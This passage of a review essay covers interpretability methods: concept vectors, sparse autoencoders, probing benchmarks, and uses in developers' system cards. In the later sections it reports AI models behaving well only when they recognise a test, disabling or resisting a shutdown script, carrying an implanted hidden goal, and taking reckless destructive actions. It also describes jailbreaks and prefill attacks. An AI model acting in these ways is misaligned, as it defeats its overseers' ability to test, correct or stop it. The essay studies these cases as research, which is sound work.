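| Prediction of where people look when they have no question to answer | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| The centre of the image | 0.46 | not reported |
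| Another worker's map | 0.62 | not reported |

On the full set of images, the network did worse than a map that ignored the question. Photographs tend to have their subject in the middle, so marking the centre was a good guess. When Das and colleagues removed the cases where that guess worked, the network did better than the map.

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human labels applies to these maps too, so even a perfect correlation would show only that the network resembles people. Das and colleagues raised a related difficulty about which regions are necessary for an answer. They thought this could not be settled well in terms of pixels, because people can often still answer with random pixels blacked out, and they asked what "the right semantic space" for such comparisons would be.

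*Meaningful Models* (Condry, 2016) began with the psychology of concepts, describing a concept as a symbol paired with a set of features. "Dog", for example, goes with fur, two ears, four legs and a tail, and the word means nothing to a person who has never connected it with those features. On this view, interpretability is a problem of signalling, because a model must present its output in a way that conveys a particular meaning to a particular user. Condry cited a rule of thumb that people find what they already know understandable, and advised designers to state a model's purpose, keep its attributes few, and build a front end that translates the output into a familiar format.

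Condry offered no experiment. His advice is sensible for a hospital tool that predicts a quantity doctors already use. But translation requires users to have a matching concept, and he did not discuss what to do if a network computes something for which they have none.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, found a way to put human concepts to a network that someone has already trained. The user defines a concept by examples, which need not come from the training data. To find out whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, the user proceeds as follows:

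1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing to the striped side and scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each zebra picture x, calculate how fast the zebra score would rise if the layer's activations moved slightly in the direction of v. This is the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the layer's activations and h turns them into the zebra score.
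5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. Kim and colleagues called this the TCAV score, for "testing with concept activation vectors".

Suppose the layer has two neurons and v is (0.8, 0.6). For one zebra picture, the gradient of the zebra score is (2, −1), so S is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. For another, it is (−1, 1), so S is −0.2. If S is positive for two more pictures, the TCAV score for the four is 3/4. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S, so a concept that raises the zebra score very slightly in every picture gets a TCAV score of 1.

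A linear classifier will find some direction even between two sets of random pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. In one layer of the GoogLeNet classifier, dots seemed to matter for zebras, but this test ruled them out. Stripes passed the test, as did some less desirable concepts, such as "female" for the class "apron".

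They also ran an experiment with an approximate ground truth. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were wrong at different rates, then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to see whether it had relied on the captions. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores matched this result. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

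Concepts chosen by users also make it easier for experts to dispute a result than a list of pixels would. A network that graded eye disease from photographs of the retina often rated mild cases as moderate. The TCAV scores showed that it gave weight to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with the moderate grade. The doctor advising the team said she would like to tell the model to give it less weight.

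The method can only test concepts that someone has chosen. If the pneumonia team had used concept vectors for age, chest pain and heart disease but not for asthma, the scores would not have revealed the most dangerous pattern in the network.

The user's name for a concept may also be wrong. Kim and colleagues built a vector for "CEO" from photographs and used it to sort pictures of stripes by similarity to it. Pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the chief executives wore suits. The photographs had defined the concept, so a reader who saw only the word "CEO" would have misunderstood the score.

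### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who want to find the model's own concepts try to avoid starting from a preset list. Single neurons are a poor alternative because many respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works if only a few features are active at a time.

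A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It approximates a layer's activations x by x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b, where each d is a learned direction, each z is the activation of the corresponding unit, and b is a constant. The autoencoder has many more units than the layer has neurons. In one standard form, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …), the error in reproducing the activations plus a penalty on using the units. Other forms fix the number of active units directly.

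Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three units with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Setting the first unit to 3 and the second to 4 reproduces the activations exactly, and so does setting the third to 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so the objective is lower with the single unit.

Whether this is the better description depends on how the network uses the two directions. If the first represents "red" and the second "bird", and later layers treat them separately, then a unit for red birds summarises the data neatly but isn't one of the network's parts. The objective doesn't capture this difference because it measures only how concise the description is.

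*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was one of the first papers to apply the method to language models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that early researchers found units in small models for things such as DNA sequences and legal terminology, and that others then scaled the method to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers also found that they could change what a model writes by fixing a unit at a high value while the model runs.

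### Naming the units

An autoencoder for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, may have 73,728 units. That is too many for people to read through, so researchers ask another language model to describe them. In a typical procedure, Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages that strongly activated a unit and asked for a short description. They then took 50 passages that activated the unit and 50 that did not, and asked a second copy of GPT-4o-mini to tell them apart using only the description. Its accuracy is the unit's interpretability score, and guessing would score about 0.5.

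This is Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation with a language model as the participant. It brings human concepts back in, because the names come from a model that learned its vocabulary from human writing. A unit that responds consistently to something English has no phrase for will get an approximate description and a mediocre score. Ranking autoencoders by their average score therefore partly ranks them by how well their units match existing words.

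### Do the units belong to the network?

Several teams have since tested sparse autoencoders on randomized models, as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random parameters. As a control, they fed the trained models random noise in place of each word. In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

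A random network has learned nothing, so high scores for its units cannot be evidence of learned computation. The scores may still be correct, because text itself consists of rare, distinct items, and Heap and colleagues showed with toy models that a random network can preserve or even sharpen this structure. A unit that responds to one particular word may describe a random network accurately, just as a saliency map of a lone digit may be right for a random classifier.

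Heap and colleagues then measured whether each unit's activity was concentrated on one word or spread over many, and found a difference that the scores had missed. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the units were becoming more abstract, but in the random models it did not. They concluded that the popular scores are insufficient, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

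Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations, which they made by combining 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of units and the correct sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, three designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations, but one of them had found only 3 of the 3,200 directions and the other two did little better. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of units active for every input, found 99.9% of the directions.

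They then made some directions much more common than others, which is closer to real text. All four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An auditor looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour would want the less common directions.

Nobody knows the true directions in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately weakened ones. In one version they fixed the directions d at random values. In another they fixed the weights that largely determine when each unit is active, also at random values. In a third they trained the directions but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 would mean no change in direction). The table shows two of their measures for Gemma-2-2B. Editing is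 the average success of attempts to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

| Version | Variation reproduced | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Activity pattern fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

An ordinary autoencoder had an interpretability score of 0.90, and the third version scored 0.88. The ordinary autoencoder and the one with random directions both scored 0.70 on a test of how well the single best unit identifies a concept, such as a text's language.

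Korznikov and colleagues say that the handicapped versions "match" the ordinary ones, which is fair only for the mildest handicap. That version lets a direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point (a cosine of 0.8), so the learned component can be three quarters as long as the random one. The versions with fully random parts did clearly worse at reproducing activations and at editing. When the activity pattern was fixed at random, only about 30% of the units had an interpretability score above 0.7. Scores on the single-unit test hardly fell, and even the version with the random activity pattern scored 0.65. With tens of thousands of units, a few will line up with any concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the current tests, not a verdict on the method.

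If the units belonged to the network, two autoencoders trained on it should also find the same ones. But Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier reports that the units depend heavily on the settings and the random starting point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". Two autoencoders can reproduce activations equally well and still divide them up differently, as the two solutions for the activations 3 and 4 did.

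### A contest on human terms

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods at detecting a concept in text and at steering a model to bring the concept into its answers. They used two sizes of Gemma 2 and sampled 500 concepts for each task from the published names of autoencoder units. Another language model wrote example texts with and without each concept. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

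Asking the model to include the concept steered it best, and fine-tuning came next. The difference in means was among the best methods for detecting the concept. It subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

The difference in means is closely related to the concept activation vector. Both turn labelled examples into a direction, so such a method unsurprisingly does best when the task is to find a concept already described in English. The autoencoder was trained without labelled examples and had to rely on the name that a language model had given one of its units. If the name was wrong, the unit lost the comparison even if it represented something real in the model.

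Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this defence by relabelling the units. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which users tag with topics such as "baseball", and looked for units that were active in posts with a given tag but not in others. They dropped units with little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each unit, where Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all of them. With these changes, sparse autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. They still did worse than prompting, though Jørgensen and Hansen thought this comparison was a little unfair because developers train language models to follow instructions.

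The reply shows that some of the earlier failure was due to bad labels. It is weaker evidence that the units are useful for steering in general, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which a good unit existed, while Wu and colleagues had fixed their concepts in advance. The fix was also to add human labels, as Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge when they describe an autoencoder as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows.

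### Concepts that people do not have yet

AxBench scores methods on how well they find what people can already describe. It cannot measure the discovery of something new, which is the main reason to look for the model's own concepts. The best evidence that there is something new to find comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero that go beyond what human players know. Four top grandmasters studied positions illustrating these concepts, and all got better at solving such positions.

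In the paper on concept activation vectors, team member Kim and her colleagues had already suggested that a superhuman network might help people improve their own abilities. With a concept vector, a person collects examples to show which concept they mean. Here the researchers instead took the concept from the network and used examples to show it to grandmasters, who needed no name for it.

Four players are enough to show that such teaching is possible, but too few to show how often it works or how much of AlphaZero's skill people could learn this way. They were also among the people best able to recognise an unfamiliar idea in a chess position. A doctor or a loan officer might get much less from a handful of typical cases.

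Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. Much like Condry, they treat interpretability as a problem of communication, but he wanted models to use words that people know, and they want to invent new ones. Some would name human concepts that people need to convey precisely to a machine, and others would name machine concepts that people need to learn. A good new word should be general enough to use in many situations, but not so general that it conveys little.

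As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes its answers more varied. People use both words to instruct the model, so the demonstration supports the half of the proposal in which people do the teaching. It provides little evidence about whether a person could learn a word for a concept that only the machine has. The grandmasters are better evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts, although they learned from positions rather than words.

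Condry's own theory allows new words. If a word gets its meaning when somebody connects it with a set of features, a person who has studied enough examples of AlphaZero's concept can attach a new word to it. Chess players presumably learned "fork" in the same way. His rule that people understand what they already know fits a user with no time to learn well.

### Words the model could say

Another approach recovers a model's internal states and their names in one step. The paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes from researchers at Anthropic, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced it to general readers in July. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers look for a direction in a layer's activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. (Strictly,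 the vocabulary consists of tokens, some of which are only parts of words.)

The researchers call their method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of derivatives. For each layer, they used a thousand varied texts to calculate how a small change in the layer's activations at one position would change the final layer's activations at that position and every later one. They averaged the results into one matrix, J, per layer. To read a new activation vector, they multiply it by J and then by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for words, which gives a ranked list of words.

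Averaging over many texts is essential because, in any single text, a direction may lead to a word for reasons peculiar to that text. If a direction leads to the word on average, the model tends to express that direction as the word.

In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model simply counted, but "halfway" and "done" ranked high on the lens, though neither word was in the instruction or the answer. The lens also brought up words such as "reward" and "bias" in one model the researchers had trained to misbehave, and "secretly" and "trick" in another. Using the lens doesn't require choosing a concept beforehand, as a concept activation vector does, or naming a unit afterwards.

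The lens still produces human words, which limits what it can find. The basic version covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its word lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers report that most of the features a model represents lie outside the part the lens can detect. When they suppress the detectable part, the model can still write fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning. If this is right, the lens's vocabulary covers much of what a model uses in deliberate reasoning but little of what it uses for other tasks.

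A high rank for "fake" also shows only that the activations tend to lead to the word "fake". To find out what the model does with that state, the researchers have to intervene. They did this for similar words, which appeared when a model seemed to have recognised that it was being tested. Removing them sometimes led to harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before.

### Can either aim do without the other?

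Starting from human concepts is enough when someone can already state the question. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender's network responds to an applicant's gender needs a good set of examples and a test of gender's effect on the output. The regulator doesn't need an inventory of everything else the network represents, and would gain nothing from a unit that no one could connect with the law.

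However, someone has to think of the regulator's question first. Doctors noticed the asthma pattern, which they had not asked about, because the model was readable. A method that recovers a network's own units could reveal unexpected patterns in networks that nobody can read. This is a strong reason to keep working on sparse autoencoders despite their scores, and to want different measures. Interpretability scores, single-unit tests and AxBench all measure how well the units match concepts that people already had. A method that found only familiar concepts would do very well on these measures but would not help find an unexpected fault.

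Finding a model's own units also requires people, because a list of 73,728 directions is no explanation until somebody learns what some of them do. But it doesn't require the concepts that people already have, as the grandmasters showed. Their improvement is the sort of result that fits Dhurandhar and colleagues' definition, since the information reduced a particular audience's errors on a particular task. It would not by itself prove that AlphaZero uses the concept, because a player can learn something valuable from a position that the program evaluates for another reason. To show that it does, researchers would have to change the program's internal state and watch its moves.

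## Do present methods state a purpose and show that they serve it?

The grandmasters' improvement at chess is the kind of evidence Lipton wanted when he told researchers to state an objective and show that they had met it. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders mostly relied on weaker evidence. They measured how accurately an autoencoder reproduced a model's activations and how few units it needed, although nobody outside the field wants either for its own sake. In 2025 several teams began testing autoencoders on tasks that people already cared about.

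### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, had put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that if the method was going to serve ambitious purposes later, it should already help with some task they could describe without mentioning interpretability. In March 2025 they reported on one such task, telling from a language model's activations whether a user was asking for something harmful.

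They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts. The harmful ones included jailbreaks, which are worded to get around a model's safety training, such as a request to play a character who obeys every instruction. The harmless ones included alarming text with an innocent instruction, such as to count its words. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocent instructions absent from the training data.

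The simple baseline was a linear probe, a linear classifier that uses all the activations in one layer of the model, here Gemma 2 9B. Smith and colleagues compared it with a classifier that used only a few units of a sparse autoencoder. They predicted that the second classifier would do better on unfamiliar prompts, because relying on a few meaningful units should make it less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

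The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used one unit could not fit the training data. With about 20 units it fit the data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's approximation of the activations performed only 0.0018 worse on familiar kinds of prompt but 0.048 worse on unfamiliar ones.

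Afterwards Smith and colleagues were less sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have outperformed the linear probe. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. The autoencoder may have missed the relevant concepts, or it may have units for the accidental patterns too. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so it provides little evidence about whether the units correspond to anything in the model. It provides much clearer evidence about the stated purpose of detecting harmful prompts, for which the linear probe is the better place to start.

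### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

Because a single task may happen to suit one method, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Examples include whether a headline had appeared on a front page, whether a sentence was grammatical and whether a tweet was happy. The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

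For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the 16 or 128 autoencoder units whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on them. They compared this classifier with five methods that used the model's activations directly: logistic regression, regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

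They tested whether autoencoder classifiers would help someone who already had the five other methods. They picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with the autoencoder classifiers among the choices and once without. Adding a choice can lower the test score. In an invented example, logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, while the autoencoder classifier scores 0.91 and then 0.87. Someone choosing between them would pick the autoencoder classifier and lose 0.02 on the test.

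With plenty of data, the autoencoder classifiers scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected the autoencoders to have an advantage in harder conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. The autoencoders gave no meaningful average gain in any of these conditions.

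The autoencoder classifiers also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test data differed in kind from the training data. One task was to recognise sentences containing "living room". A unit that an automatic procedure had described as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 in English. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the unit did not respond to the French phrase, a failure that a reader of the description would have had no reason to expect.

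The choice of baseline made a large difference. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for autoencoders on a single dataset when they used each unit's highest activity anywhere in the text instead of its activity on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which the autoencoder classifier won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the rival methods still used only the last token, and the share fell to 8.7% once they could also combine information from the whole text. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team recalled that apparent improvements from autoencoders had repeatedly disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

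### Finding what nobody was looking for

Both teams found that autoencoders could reveal flaws in a dataset, a use that their scores did not measure. Smith and colleagues noticed that a unit for question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for them. They removed this difference before comparing the methods, so the linear probe that outperformed the autoencoder had benefited from a correction the autoencoder prompted. They thought they might never have noticed the problem from linear probes alone.

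Kantamneni and colleagues found a unit that responded to ungrammatical sentences, including some that an established dataset labelled grammatical. Many of these did look ungrammatical. When three language models judged 1,000 sentences from the dataset, the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. In another dataset, of human and ChatGPT text, a unit for punctuation led the researchers to discover that ChatGPT's passages more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

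They later found that logistic regression could reveal both problems, and concluded that autoencoders had no special advantage here. This comparison is less fair than their others, because they went back to the baseline after they had learned from the autoencoder what to look for, and a known fault is easier to find than a new one.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to defend the method. It accepts that autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts, such as harmful intent, but argues that they are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. If so, the negative results come from testing autoencoders for the wrong purpose. The probing team was more cautious. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they allowed that some future kind of autoencoder might be useful for understanding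 or controlling models, but distinguished this from believing that current ones are.

Chris Potts replied to sceptics about the whole field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that was among the best of its time, and the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for some language models. In both cases, work meant to help people understand networks also helped them build better ones. Someone who judged the work on induction heads only by an objective fixed beforehand might have missed its most practical result.

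A fair test of discovery needs a fault that the experimenters know about and the searchers do not.

### The hidden-aim audit

Marks and colleagues ran such a test in 2025. They fine-tuned a language model (trained it further) to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to find it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) praises the exercise as a task that is fundamentally about understanding a model and still has a right answer. It also lists extracting the hidden goal as one of the things sparse autoencoders had been useful for.

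In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, this is close to an application-grounded evaluation, because the participants were researchers doing the kind of work the tools are for.

The result is harder to interpret because of the data the searchers had. According to Google DeepMind, a small fraction of the documents in the searchers' dataset were the obviously suspicious ones used to implant the goal, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search of the documents by meaning. A developer auditing its own model would also have its training data, but if a goal arose by accident, that data might not contain a set of documents describing it. Google DeepMind thought it highly unclear whether the same approach would work on a real case.

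The caveat also affects how much credit interpretability deserves. If an autoencoder unit leads a researcher to the suspicious documents, it has served as a search tool, and a tool that works only on text might have found them too. To measure what access to a model's internals adds, an experimenter would have to compare teams that differ only in that access.

Simple methods can be hard to beat at this kind of work. In a prefill attack, a researcher writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue, which requires no understanding of the network. Google DeepMind reports that such attacks were the best available way to get models to reveal secret knowledge.

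### Judging methods by useful tasks

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team drew a general policy from these experiences. They had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and were disappointed by how little progress they and others had made. They now recommend that researchers pick a meaningful step towards the safe development of advanced AI, which they call a North Star, and then a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and would show progress towards it. They advise trying the simplest methods on the task first and inventing new ones only when those fail. They thank Been Kim, who co-organised the first WHI, among others who had made such points earlier.

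Their main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's usual tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising that it was being tested, and behaved well in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations for a single pair of prompts to find a direction that represented this awareness. When the team subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had hoped would supply cleaner directions, did no better.

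This is a good example of a method serving a stated purpose, though the purpose was to repair a test, not to explain the model. The 8% also depends on what the direction contains. If the direction included something related to misbehaviour itself, subtracting it might have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. Google DeepMind doubted this had happened but said researchers should check for it.

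In another case, the team investigated a model's behavior without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer due to shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

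A proxy task can test understanding. Google DeepMind suggests that researchers who think they understand something should use that understanding to make a prediction that could fail. For example, if one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply with them.

The team also warns against trusting any proxy too much. A lie detector that detects only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score perfectly on a test made up of such cases but miss strategic deception. A useful task comes closer than reconstruction error to measuring what people want, but it can still leave out what matters most.

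### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the weight-sparse transformers, replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He gave two main reasons to keep trying to understand networks completely.

Some hypotheses are hard to tell apart by watching what a model does. A cooperative model and one pretending to cooperate may give the same answers. Gao compared methods that give a little information at a time to printing a few values from a faulty program, and full understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the whole program as it runs and quickly exposes several wrong assumptions at once.

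His other reason is that future systems will probably be very different from present ones. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. The French "living room" sentences are a small example of what can happen without that knowledge, since the classifier looked almost perfect until the data changed.

Gao admitted that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but thought researchers could still measure progress towards it. They can replace a model's activations with those an explanation predicts and see whether the model still performs well, or test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest of these measures, so researchers use weaker ones and should try to strengthen them.

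This reply answers the objection that ambitious work has no feedback, but not the objection that it may never prove useful. One commenter on Gao's essay thought that full understanding was unattainable because models absorb more detail from the world than any person could hold in mind. In the commenter's view, even answering one question would require knowing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidated the answer. If Gao meant only that people should get more reliable answers to particular questions, the commenter saw little difference between that goal and the pragmatic approach.

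Another commenter defended ambitious work differently, arguing that if developers use a simple signal of bad behaviour to correct a model, they give it an incentive to hide the signal, and that a deeper understanding may be harder to evade. But in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda argued that the field's best tools contain errors that rule out very confident conclusions, even if models do not try to conceal their thoughts. He wanted interpretability to be one safeguard among several.

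Critics also attacked the pragmatic policy itself. One commenter objected that nobody can describe the benefits of the most important discoveries in advance, and imagined Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. A blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, calls the position an unstable compromise and argues that researchers should "either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric".

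Google DeepMind accepted that some researchers should follow their curiosity and reported that the team disagreed about how many. It argued that the next researcher to join the field would do more good on a task with clear feedback. The probing experiments and the Sonnet 4.5 case cannot settle this judgement about how to divide effort. They show that one ambitious method did not beat simple ones on several tasks, which leaves open whether a complete understanding would be useful.

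### Interpretability in system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and the safety tests they ran. These documents support a decision to release the model, so they are an important place to see whether interpretability serves a purpose outside research.

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described several interpretability methods as practical tools. They included sparse autoencoder units, attribution graphs and activation oracles. Attribution graphs trace how features influence one another on the way to an output, and activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations.

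The April card for Claude Mythos Preview went further. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary, reports that Anthropic used an automated system to flag transcripts from the model's training. Anthropic also found directions for emotions by comparing activations on stories whose characters felt them. Adding the directions for positive emotions to the model's activations made it take more destructive actions, and adding those for negative emotions made it take fewer. An intervention like this is better evidence than a unit's name, and the sign of the effect would have been hard to guess.

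Another tool in that card, the activation verbalizer, is a version of the model trained to describe an activation in words. According to the summary, the verbalizer may confabulate, but Anthropic treated a concept as well supported if it appeared consistently at several positions in the text. This agreement makes a random error unlikely, but it protects much less against a systematic one, since the verbalizer could make the same mistake every time.

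Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) adds a check in which a second model has to reconstruct the original activation from the verbalizer's description alone. A description unrelated to the activation would fail, but one that helps the second model could still mislead a human reader. In a test that tempted Claude to commit blackmail, Claude wrote nothing about being tested, but the descriptions indicated that it suspected a test. Anthropic found such signs in fewer than 1% of the real conversations it examined, which suggests that the method does not produce signs of suspicion indiscriminately.

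Anthropic made the strongest claim in June, in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive". This matters for correcting the behaviour, because a model that misjudges an action needs a different remedy from one that recognises the problem and proceeds.

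"Aware" can mean several things here. The analyses might show only that the idea of wrongdoing was present in the activations, as it would be in a model reading a crime report. A stronger claim is that the model applied the idea to its own action, and the strongest is that it took the idea into account in its decision. Each claim needs its own test, and researchers would have to alter the internal state to establish the last.

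*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar complaint about another Anthropic model. It praises the card for acknowledging its limits but argues that some verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant. The card may underestimate how often the model recognises a test, and the models that help evaluate Opus 4.8 come largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

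In September, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. By then, interpretability had helped Anthropic describe why models misbehaved and notice when they recognised a test, but Anthropic still needed to learn from incidents. To meet Lipton's standard, a developer would also have to say in advance which internal findings would count against releasing a model, and how often its methods miss a problem or raise a false alarm.

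### Whose purposes count?

When people state a purpose in advance, they can choose between methods without a general definition of interpretability. Researchers didn't have to decide whether a linear probe is interpretable to see that it detected harmful intent better than the autoencoder did. The work on the Gemini shutdowns comes close to demonstrating Krishnan's argument for pursuing such goals directly.

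In its essay, Google DeepMind also treats it as unimportant whether its new programme is really mechanistic interpretability. An appendix nevertheless defines "mechanistic" as concerning a model's weights and activations, and "interpretability" as understanding or explaining the model's behaviour. The team then widened its scope from work that meets both definitions to work that meets either. The essay's leading example of what interpretability researchers should do, subtracting test awareness from Sonnet 4.5, is mechanistic but not interpretability under these definitions.

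The purposes themselves are open to dispute, however, and the choice of purpose can determine which method looks best. Sparse autoencoders do badly at detecting known concepts but look more promising for noticing unknown ones. The North Stars that Google DeepMind recommends all concern the safety of advanced AI. A rejected loan applicant who wants to contest the decision has a definite purpose too, but a better way to stop models from recognising tests does not help that person. Weller's distinction between an explanation's audience and its beneficiary also applies to research programmes, because whoever sets the tasks decides who will benefit.

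Choosing a task also doesn't settle what "understand" means when understanding is the purpose. Researchers may correctly predict that removing one direction will make a model comply with harmful requests and still not know how the model recognises that a request is harmful. One person could count the prediction as understanding, while another could ask for the rest of the mechanism. They would still disagree about what interpretability requires, but they could name the next prediction that would have to come true.
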